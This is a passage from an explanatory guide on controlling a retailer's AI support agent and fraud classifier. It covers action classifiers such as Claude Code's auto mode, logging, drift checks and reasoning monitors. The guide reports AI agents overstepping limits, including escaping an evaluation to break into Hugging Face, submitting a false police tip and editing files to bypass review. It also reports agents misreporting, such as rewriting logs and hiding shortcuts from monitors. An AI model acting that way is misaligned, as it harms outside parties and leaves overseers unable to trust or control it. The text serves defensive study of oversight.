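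| Shift after a new product line | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits lost sales |
| Invented refund policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refund to the wrong customer | Limits | Prevents, if the customer logged in | Nothing | Nothing |
| Use of a found credential | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing |

The limits help with three of the four behavioural risks and two of the four adversarial ones. They don't stop the agent from inventing a policy, because it needs no system permissions to promise a customer something untrue.

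These limits also do not prevent harm that falls within the authority the agent needs for its work. Suppose a mother and daughter, both Ms Patel, live at the same address and buy without accounts. The mother emails about a torn coat, the lookup tool returns her daughter's order, and the agent refunds £60 to the daughter's card. The agent is allowed to read that order and issue that refund, and £60 is well below both caps. A customer who lies about a torn coat would get £60 in the same way. If the agent made eight mistaken refunds of this size a week, the retailer would lose £480 without reaching any limit. Lowering the cap on a single refund to £50 would send such refunds to staff for approval, along with most of the legitimate ones.

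## Checking outputs and actions before they take effect

A £60 refund to the wrong Ms Patel breaks none of the retailer's limits, and neither does an email reply promising her a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The wrapper therefore has to check both refunds and replies before they take effect.

### Checks on what the text contains

Format validation is the least expensive check to run. For example, ordinary code can confirm that an agent's call to a refund tool names an existing order and requests no more than the customer paid. It would reject a £600 refund on a £60 coat, which is probably a mistake by the agent. Validation does less against attackers, because a hidden instruction can ask for a valid call. Excluding free text from the format helps a little, since an attacker then can't have the agent write a malicious link into a "reason" field for staff to click.

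A scan for personal or secret data searches each reply for things that shouldn't leave the company. Card numbers are easy to recognise because a formula links the last digit to the others. A scanner that applies the formula can ignore about nine in ten 16-digit tracking numbers. Addresses follow no formula, but the wrapper can compare any address in a reply with those on the customer's own account. If a reply to Ms Patel contains Mr Khan's address, the wrapper holds it, whether an attacker planted an instruction or the agent mixed up two orders. The scan will probably miss more attacks than accidents, because an attacker can use a hidden instruction to make the agent spell out the digits as words, whereas accidental leaks are rarely disguised.

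In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a scan of this kind as part of Caper, a larger check for coding agents. Caper runs each command in a closed environment, records whether it reads files that hold passwords, and searches its output for patterns such as the opening line of a private key. A second model then allows or blocks the command. Of the tasks that risked an information leak, 27.2% ended in harm with no check and 4.3% with Caper. The scan accounts for only part of this reduction, because Caper also records network connections and changes to files.

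Catching the invented refund policy requires comparing the agent's draft with source documents. A second model splits the draft into separate claims, finds the closest passage in the retailer's policy for each one, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. If the draft gives Ms Patel 60 days to return a coat and the policy gives her 30, the wrapper returns the draft to the agent with the passage attached. Absent claims are harder to handle, because harmless statements such as "I'm sorry about your coat" also have no source. The retailer should therefore check only statements about money, deadlines and customers' rights. The check can't find mistakes in the policy itself. An attacker who adds a page to the source documents could also get a false claim labelled as supported, so only documents that staff control should count as sources.

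Making confidence scores less precise protects only against attackers. OWASP recommends rounding a model's scores, reporting them in broad ranges or leaving them out. A fraudster who saw the score fall from 0.91 to 0.88 after changing the basket would make more changes of that kind. One who learns only that the shop held the order has to keep guessing, though OWASP warns that attackers can still estimate hidden scores by sending many slightly different inputs. The retailer already hides the scores from its customers, but it should show them to the staff who review held orders, because they need to know whether an order scored 0.81 or 0.99.

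Sending uncertain predictions to a person mainly addresses the classifier's own errors. Which predictions to send depends on what an error costs. If nobody reviews an order, the retailer has to ship it or refuse it. Let p be the probability of fraud, c the cost of the goods and m the profit on an honest sale. Shipping then loses pc on average, and refusing loses (1 − p)m. A review saves the most where the two losses are equal, which happens at

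$$p = \frac{m}{c + m}$$

This is the profit as a share of the price. It is 0.33 for a £120 coat with £40 profit, and 0.08 for a £720 phone with £60 profit. At these scores, a correct decision saves about £27 on average for the coat and £55 for the phone. Staff with little time should therefore review a phone order that scores 0.08 before a coat order that scores 0.5. The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, but the phone scores won't be until the retailer has retrained the classifier.

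| Check | Against attacks and misuse | Against misbehaviour | What still gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Little | Impossible or malformed calls | A valid call for the wrong order |
| Scan for personal data | Leaks by a redirected agent | Accidental leaks | Data in disguise |
| Comparison with sources | Little | Invented policies | Errors in the sources |
| Coarser scores | Slows evasion and copying | Nothing | Patient guessing |
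| Uncertain cases to a person | Evasion that only half works | Doubtful predictions | Confident errors |

### Which actions auto mode reviews

None of these checks can establish whether anyone wanted an action. Deleting a folder, for example, is fine if the user asked for it but may be a disaster otherwise. Anthropic published the design of Claude Code's auto mode on 25 March 2026. In this mode, an action classifier makes this judgement instead of the programmer. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default in the terminal on every plan.

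Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately runs actions that only read or search, and any command the user has approved in advance through a narrow rule, such as one for running the project's tests. It suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because a script can do almost anything. Except for a list of protected files, edits to files in the project folder also skip review, because programmers can inspect and undo them through the project's history. The classifier reviews most other actions, including operating system commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

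Exempting file edits from the classifier leaves a gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as cancelling old computing jobs, in a test environment where the project folder also held the list of jobs. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the list instead. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that skipped the classifier, and 51 of those affected things the user hadn't authorised. The test may exaggerate the problem, since a real job queue would rarely sit in an editable file beside the code. The retailer can avoid the gap by attaching its check to the effect instead of the tool, so that the payment system rejects any refund the check hasn't approved, however the agent tries to issue it.

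### Two stages, with part of the record missing

The action classifier is itself a language model. Its written instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside the company, switching off logs or searching password stores. They also list a few exceptions. Users can add their own rules and name the servers they trust.

Careful reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive, so the classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single word to allow or block the action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the second stage receives the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. For example, the first stage may block an agent from uploading a log file because data is leaving the machine. The second stage can work out that the user asked for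 the upload and that the server is on the trusted list.

In the March design, both stages received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code now also includes the project's standing instructions, but it still removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent about to delete something can give a persuasive reason for doing so, such as that the user implicitly agreed earlier, and the classifier might accept it.

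An attacker's text reaches an agent mainly through tool results, so removing them from the classifier's input keeps that text away from the classifier. If a file contains an instruction to post the agent's passwords to a website "for validation", the classifier never receives the file and doesn't need it, because it can compare the upload with the user's request, which didn't mention posting passwords. The separate probe that scans tool results has to protect the agent itself from such text.

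Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

However, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up. At the retailer, it would receive a refund call for order 48213 and a message about a torn coat, but it couldn't tell which Ms Patel had placed the order.

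Claude Code partly solves a similar problem by collecting some facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, it checks whether the project contains any and passes the result to the classifier. The retailer's wrapper could fetch the order's owner, price and payment card from the database in the same way, and leave out order notes and any other field that customers can write in.

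The retailer also has to change the standard its check applies. A programmer can authorise almost anything in her own project, so her messages are a reasonable guide to what the agent may do. Ms Patel can ask for a refund but can't authorise one. If the check compared each refund with the customer's wishes, it would pass every refund a customer talked the agent into giving. It should instead compare each refund with the refund policy and the order record.

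### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user to approve actions manually.

These limits matter because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a harmful action. If it missed 17% of harmful attempts and its errors were independent, an agent that tried three versions of a harmful action would get at least one through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that detects one version will often detect the next.

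Some runs have no user present to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action now doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent keep trying to get a blocked action through. The retailer's agent always works unattended, so its wrapper should end the run after the third block and pass the conversation to staff.

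### Error rates and the typical miss

In March Anthropic reported how both stages performed on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through 39 more of the leaks and five or six more of the overeager actions. That trade-off makes sense for a coding agent that takes thousands of steps, since users tend to switch off a check that constantly raises false alarms. The retailer, by contrast, pays only about 170 refunds a day. If the same rates applied, the first stage alone would wrongly hold about 14 of them. Staff could clear those in about half an hour, and the retailer would miss fewer bad refunds than with both stages.

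All 10,000 ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The leaks were artificial, and many disguised the data.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer examines only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also included attacks involving destructive deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer denied 90.2% of the attacks, almost the same share as for overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the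 additional misses too minor to block.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push correctly but treats the user's request as permission for it. It can also treat one earlier approval as permission for every similar action.

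Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to its current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is too vague, and an approval normally covers one action. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces such an instruction only while the message remains in the record, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation.

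Consent is easier to establish with a button. A customer who clicks the retailer's cancellation link, for example, has clearly chosen to cancel that order.

### When the request or the command hides the problem

Auto mode did far worse in two independent tests, each focused on one difficulty. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests that left some doubt about what the user had authorised. A typical request asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a range of ticket numbers that also included other people's jobs. The classifier reviewed 91 unauthorised actions and let through 64, a miss rate of 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions. Including the file edits that skipped review, the overall miss rate was 81.0%.

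Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also ran the test in the spring, on an older model. Their result is still more relevant to the misdirected refund, where the right and wrong customers are easy to confuse because they have the same surname. A general-purpose action classifier probably won't tell the two customers apart unless the wrapper supplies the facts.

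Wu and colleagues tested commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do. Programmers often run `make clean` to delete temporary files, but the command follows a script in the project, and that script could also delete the source code. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in classifier in the same program. The experiment used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so it is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

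A stricter classifier would not have solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's approver only the conversation and the command, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts. When the approver had a report of what the command had done, it blocked 1.0% of them, and harm fell to 7.8%. Willison had described the same weakness in August. Instructions in a malicious software package might direct the agent to download files before running its tests, and the download program might itself steal data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop that.

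Caper runs a command to gather evidence before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command with the network off, and restores the copy if the approver blocks the result. This adds about half a second to each allowed command. The method works only for effects that stay inside the workspace, and a program that detects the test could delay its damage until later.

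The retailer can't take back a refund once it is issued, but its payment system could first return a preview showing £60 going to the card ending 4417 for Hannah Patel's grey scarf. The check could then compare the preview with the complaint, which came from Meera Patel and was about a torn coat.

### Compared with a person who clicks "approve"

Auto mode replaced a person's approval, so it should be compared with how people respond to the same prompts. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of them, and in August that they approved 97%. These high rates prove little alone, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts.

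For a direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing except record the tester's answer.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

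Auto mode blocked 937 commands, 800 of which a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Asking a person to confirm everything auto mode allows would therefore stop very few additional commands if that person reviewed as these testers did.

The large gap is hard to dismiss, but people probably do better at work than they did in this study. The testers had no project of their own at risk and little reason to suspect that a prompt mattered. A retailer's finance clerk who is responsible for the money may well read more carefully. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the test, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this experiment. Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands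 still got past auto mode and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic also commissioned outside attack tests, but those don't compare auto mode with human reviewers.

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

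This comparison is weaker evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because the sessions were not randomly assigned. An engineer working on a live database might choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, and her sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever mode was safer. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower, without the mode being any safer, if the safety systems flagged many of its sessions for attempts that the classifier had already blocked. The comparison does come from real work, unlike the experiment.

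Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Some customers take similar precautions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each call when he works on live systems. At Garner Health, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

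### Which decisions the retailer should give to a person

Human approval is worth the delay when the decision is rare, a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, and the person can find out something the automatic check can't. The retailer's 170 daily refunds are too frequent to meet the first condition. At two minutes each, approving them all would take more than five and a half hours a day, and by the afternoon staff would probably be clicking through them as the testers did.

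The retailer should send these to staff instead:

- refunds that would take the total on an order above £200, which the payment system already holds
- refunds where more than one recent order fits the customer's name and postcode, unless the customer can give the order number
- payments for which a wrong decision would cost the most, such as a phone order with a score near 0.08
- replies that promise something the policy doesn't support, if the agent's second draft repeats the promise
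- conversations in which the action check has blocked three attempts

If there were 25 of these cases a day, two employees could split them and each stay well below the 50 prompts after which the testers caught so little. They would also have time to follow up. In the case of the two Ms Patels, an employee could phone the customer and ask what she bought. The screen should show the amount, the name on the order, the card and the reason for the hold. It should hide the agent's explanation, at least until the employee has formed a view, because a plausible story could persuade a tired person as easily as it could persuade a classifier.

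A customer who lies about a torn coat shouldn't automatically go on the list, because an employee can't spot the lie in the message either. Asking for the coat back before paying the refund would protect better against false claims.

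## Monitoring the running system and responding to incidents

Some bad refunds will pass all of the retailer's checks, and the money will reach the wrong card. The retailer then depends on its records to discover the mistake and on its staff to act on it.

### What to log

Suppose Meera Patel phones in September because the refund for her torn coat never arrived. To find out that £60 went to Hannah Patel in July, an employee has to reconstruct the whole conversation. OWASP recommends logging each step with enough detail to link it to the others. For the support agent, the log should contain:

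- the customer's message and attachment, and the agent's reply
- each tool call, with its arguments and its result
- the version of the model and of its standing instructions
- who authorised the action (a fixed rule, the action check or a named employee) and which customer the agent was serving
- anything a control flagged or blocked
- the time, and a conversation number that also appears in the logs of the order database and the payment system

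For the fraud classifier, the retailer logs the order details, the score, the model version and the decision. It adds the outcome to the record when the cardholder's bank reverses the payment or the deadline for a reversal passes.

Logging the model version can help staff trace a change in the agent's behaviour to an update. The version is easy to leave out because the retailer rents the model and the supplier decides when to update it. Suppose staff correct about two policies a day that the agent invented until 3 March, and nine a day from 4 March. If the log shows that the model version changed on the night of 3 March, they have a likely cause within minutes.

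The agent must not be able to edit its own log. An attacker who takes over an agent has reason to hide the evidence, and in the AI Security Institute's July test an agent rewrote the record of its earlier activity to look harmless with no attacker involved. The wrapper should therefore write the log to storage that none of the agent's tools can reach. OWASP also suggests making later changes detectable. Software computes a hash, a short number that changes if the text changes, and signs it, while an outside service certifies the time. The hash should cover the input, the output and the model version together. A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so a signature on the output alone proves little about how that output was produced.

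Logging can also fail because somebody turns it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, to which about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The retailer should control blocking and logging separately, so that turning off a check still leaves an entry in the log. It should also set up an alert for when the number of log entries drops sharply while orders keep arriving.

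The logs hold addresses and complaints that a thief would want, and privacy law limits how long the retailer may store them, so it shouldn't keep everything forever. But if banks can reverse a payment up to four months later, deleting the classifier's entries after 90 days would destroy evidence the retailer may still need.

### Queries that look suspicious only as a series

OWASP describes small changes between inputs, combined with steadily rising confidence, as typical of evasion. Suppose a fraudster orders goods worth £640, and the classifier's score of 0.88 puts the order on hold. The next order from the same device is for £590 and scores 0.84, and the one after that is for £540 and scores 0.79, so it ships. Any one of these orders could have come from an honest customer, but the sequence looks like a search for the threshold, because the amount falls slightly each time and the classifier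 becomes more confident that the order is honest.

Copying a model leaves a different trace. The attacker wants to learn how the classifier responds to every kind of input, so the queries may be unusually random, unusually even or spread across the whole input range. For example, a real customer is unlikely to order one pair of socks, then nine coats, then a belt for delivery to another country.

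The retailer has to decide which queries to count together. A credit-risk model was once copied with 1,150 queries. If a fraudster spreads that many over 50 accounts, each account sends only 23. The retailer will then find nothing by counting queries per account, but may find all 50 accounts by counting per device, card or delivery address. An honest customer whose order is on hold may also remove an item and try again, which looks the same as the fraudster's first two attempts. The retailer should therefore respond mildly at first, for example by sending the next order to staff instead of closing the account.

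This kind of monitoring mostly covers attackers, and only those who practise their attacks on the retailer's own system. The same counting also reveals an agent stuck in a loop.

### A drift check with delayed labels

A classifier can also get worse while everyone who uses it behaves normally. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and articles on detecting this. The review distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. The retailer has data drift when it starts to sell phones. It has concept drift if thieves begin to use old, trusted accounts, because the same order details can then have a different right answer. The right answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so teams commonly monitor the inputs and outputs instead.

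A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index. The retailer sorts orders into bands by value and compares each band's share in the training data, *e*, with its share this week, *a*:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

By a widespread rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large one. The retailer gets 1,000 orders a day:

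| Order value | Training data | Week with 20 phones a day | Week with 150 phones a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £100 | 40% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
| £100 to £199 | 50% | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| £200 to £399 | 9% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| £400 or more | 1% | 3.0% | 15.9% |
| **Index** | | **0.02** | **0.43** |

In the busier week the top band contributes 0.41 of the index's 0.43, so staff know to look at the phones. But the index doesn't reach 0.1 until phones make up more than 5% of orders, and by then a screen that checks each order would already have held hundreds of phone orders. The index is more useful for slow changes in which no single order looks odd, such as a gradual move from coats to T-shirts.

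The retailer can run the same calculation on the classifier's scores. If the classifier gives every phone order a high score, the share of orders above the threshold might jump from 1% to 16% within a day, an obvious change. If it gives phone orders low scores, perhaps because most of the buyers have old accounts, the overall scores hardly change. The retailer then knows that its customers are buying different things, but it has to wait for the outcomes of those orders to learn whether the classifier still works.

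Suppose the retailer had shipped phones on the classifier's score alone, that 0.5% of the clothing orders it ships turn out to be fraudulent, and that the figure for phones is 4%. Suppose also that cardholders dispute 20% of the fraudulent orders within 30 days and the rest over the following three months. One week's orders then look like this:

| | Clothing | Phones | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders shipped | 5,950 | 1,050 | 7,000 |
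| Fraudulent orders among them | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Disputed within 30 days | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Disputes expected by then at the usual 0.5% | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Disputes over a recent week's orders are still coming in, so that week should be compared with earlier weeks as they stood at the same age. On that comparison, 14 disputes is twice the normal number, and fraud has doubled. A manager who instead divides the 14 disputes by the week's 7,000 orders gets 0.2%. The usual figure for weeks whose disputes are complete is 0.5%, so the manager would think fraud had fallen by more than half. Chance alone would produce a count as high as 14 about once in 80 weeks, so the manager might still wait for another week's figures. Eight disputes over phones, where one would be normal, are too many to attribute to chance, so the retailer should count disputes separately for each new product.

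Even this check comes too late to rely on alone. By the time the first week's orders are 30 days old, the retailer has sent thieves about 210 phones, which cost it nearly £139,000.

The seller can get some answers sooner by picking 20 phone orders a day at random and verifying the buyer before shipping. At five minutes each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, and it would turn up five or six frauds in the first week. Staff also find out whether the orders held by the classifier are fraudulent, but checking those doesn't reveal the frauds it misses, as a random sample can.

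All of this works whether the behaviour of honest customers or of thieves has changed. A rise in disputes doesn't show which group changed, so staff have to look at the disputed orders to decide whether to retrain the classifier on phones or look for a gang.

### Action histories

Staff monitor the agent's sequences of steps. OWASP suggests alerts for a high rate of refused requests, for sensitive actions soon after the agent has read outside material, and for departures from the usual sequence. At the retailer, the agent normally looks up an order before it issues a refund, so a refund without a lookup deserves attention. A failed lookup followed by an attempt to log in to the database also deserves attention, because the agent may have found the password in the order note.

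Staff can also search the log for incidents that raised no alert at the time, provided they search the right records. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

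Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, or 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The reviewing model came from the same family as the models being investigated, which is some reason for caution, but it is reassuring that it found all four known cases.

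### Written reasoning as a signal

Many language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read these steps and alert staff. The steps may help distinguish a mistake from an attack even when the logged actions look identical. An agent that confused two customers may write "the surname matches, so this must be her order", while one that obeyed an instruction hidden in an attachment may write "the document asks me to forward this".

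A model's reasoning can also show that it recognised a limit and went past it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described its own conduct towards an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" before it carried on. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but it didn't run them on the evaluations involved. It estimates that the monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened, but reasoning this explicit would have been hard for any competent monitor to miss.

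A model's written reasoning is a fragile signal because the model itself produces it. OWASP warns that this reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action, so a model can act on something it never writes down. Training can widen this gap. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

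*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the first figure would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more honest. A monitor that relied only on the reasoning could have found at most about 89% of shortcuts under normal training and about 64% after the penalty. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

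The retailer doesn't train the agent's model, so it should ask the supplier whether its training does this. The retailer could create a milder version of the problem itself by rewriting the agent's standing instructions until the alerts stop, without checking whether the bad actions have stopped too. It should investigate when the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but it shouldn't drop an investigation just because the reasoning offers an innocent explanation.

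### An alert that did not stop a test

OpenAI received a usable warning two weeks before models from one of its tests entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about activity inside the company's research systems. Responders traced the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

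The decision is easier to understand given that the evaluation asked models to attack software, so alerts about hostile activity probably looked like a sign that the test was working. The staff also lacked important information. An internal team had seen models reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant this was.

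OpenAI acted on the next alert, on 5 July, by taking a compromised system offline, revoking credentials and blocking the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July models got out again by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had responded as it would to an intruder, by closing the way in, but this left the cause in place. The same kind of model was still working on the same tasks, some of which may have had no solution, so it had reason to look for another route.

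Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own side, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when disclosing its part in the incident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. By then the models had also reached some of OpenAI's defences. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool.

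OpenAI's reasoning monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This new rule reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when staff could let the run continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own report, staff are responsible for it for now and automatic termination is still under development. Anthropic, according to Fortune, has built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

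### A false tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, searched the site's records and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

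Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this kind of action, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, among four types of unintended behaviour that Anthropic found. Another is working around a restriction to reach data that requires a fee or an access token. Anthropic says all the cases it has identified had minimal effect, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia tip did little damage only because it was stopped by a spam filter that Anthropic neither ran nor knew about. If the tip had reached a detective, the police would have wasted a few hours at most before an apology the next morning, but before an apology 81 days later they might have interviewed people who had nothing to do with the murder.

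An alert for this case would have been simple, because an agent that practises on random web pages has few good reasons to submit a form to the police. The retailer's email tool is a similar boundary, so any message it sends to someone outside the conversation should raise an alert the same day, even if the text is harmless.

### A response procedure for the retailer

The retailer should write down its thresholds before anything happens, because staff under pressure tend to find reasons to wait:

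| Signal | Threshold | Immediate response | Who or what responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries a password from an order note | One attempt | End the conversation and cancel its token | Wrapper, at once |
| A reply has gone out with another customer's data | One reply | Switch off the agent's order lookups and page staff | Wrapper, at once |
| Linked accounts send similar orders with falling scores | Three in a day | Hold the next order | Payment service, at once |
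| Index for order values | Above 0.25 | Send orders for the new product to staff | Data scientist, same day |
| Invented policies that staff correct | Twice the usual weekly number | Have staff approve replies about refunds | Support manager, same day |

The agent can issue a refund in seconds, so the most serious signals need an automatic response. A hijacked agent could use up the £15,000 daily refund cap during OpenAI's 30 minutes of checking. But for a slow change in the mix of orders, an automatic shutdown would do more harm than responding a few hours later.

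Suppose a scan of sent emails finds that the agent sent Mr Khan's last order to a stranger after reading an attachment. The wrapper switches off lookups for all conversations and pages the employee on call. She should be allowed to stop the agent completely without asking anyone, even if the alert may be false. If the agent handles 60 conversations an hour, stopping it for half an hour makes about 30 customers wait. A second person should have to approve the restart and explain why it is safe.

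She then revokes the agent's credentials at the database and the payment system. OWASP advises that revocation must work without the agent's cooperation, so a message telling the agent to stop is not enough. If only one conversation is affected, she can revoke just that conversation's token. If the attacker sent the same attachment in 40 emails, she has to revoke the tokens for every affected conversation.

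The retailer runs each conversation in a temporary container and deletes the container afterwards. To preserve the evidence, the employee has to freeze the container before it is deleted and suspend the automatic deletion of logs. She saves the attachment, the agent's instructions, the model version and the full list of tool calls. Then she searches the logs for other conversations with the same attachment or the same sequence of steps, and notes which logs the search didn't cover. Anthropic's first search was incomplete because it skipped this step. The retailer should tell Mr Khan what happened as soon as the facts are clear, and privacy law may set a deadline for telling the regulator.

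Before the agent goes back into service, the retailer replays the conversation several times against a test copy of the database. Blocking only that attachment would repeat OpenAI's mistake of 5 July. If the agent still tries to look up strangers' orders when the wording changes, staff should restore it without the lookup tool until the database enforces a narrower permission. Going back to an older version of the model helps if a recent update caused the problem, but it wouldn't fix the fraud classifier's problem with phones, because the older version had never been trained on phones either.

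### How much harm comes first

Monitoring covers both families of risk, and for several of the retailer's risks it is the only control that reveals them at all. It usually does so after the first harm:

| Risk | What reveals it | Likely harm before anyone can act |
|---|---|---|
| Payments shaped to pass the classifier | A series of similar orders, or later disputes | A few parcels, or weeks of them |
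| Instructions hidden in an email | A lookup or refund that doesn't fit the request | The first leak or payment |
| Copying the classifier | Unusually systematic orders | Part of the copy |
| Coaxed refund | Repeated claims by one customer | The first few refunds |
| Shift after a new product line | The index, the scores or later disputes | Days or weeks of wrong decisions |
| Invented refund policy | Staff corrections and complaints | Every such reply until somebody notices |
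| Refund to the wrong customer | A nightly comparison of refunds with complaints | One day's wrong refunds |
| Use of a found credential | A login attempt by the agent | None, if the login fails |

Responding quickly helps most when the retailer can still undo the harm or prevent more of it. Once Mr Khan's order has leaked, for example, a quick response protects only the customers whose orders the stranger would have asked for next.

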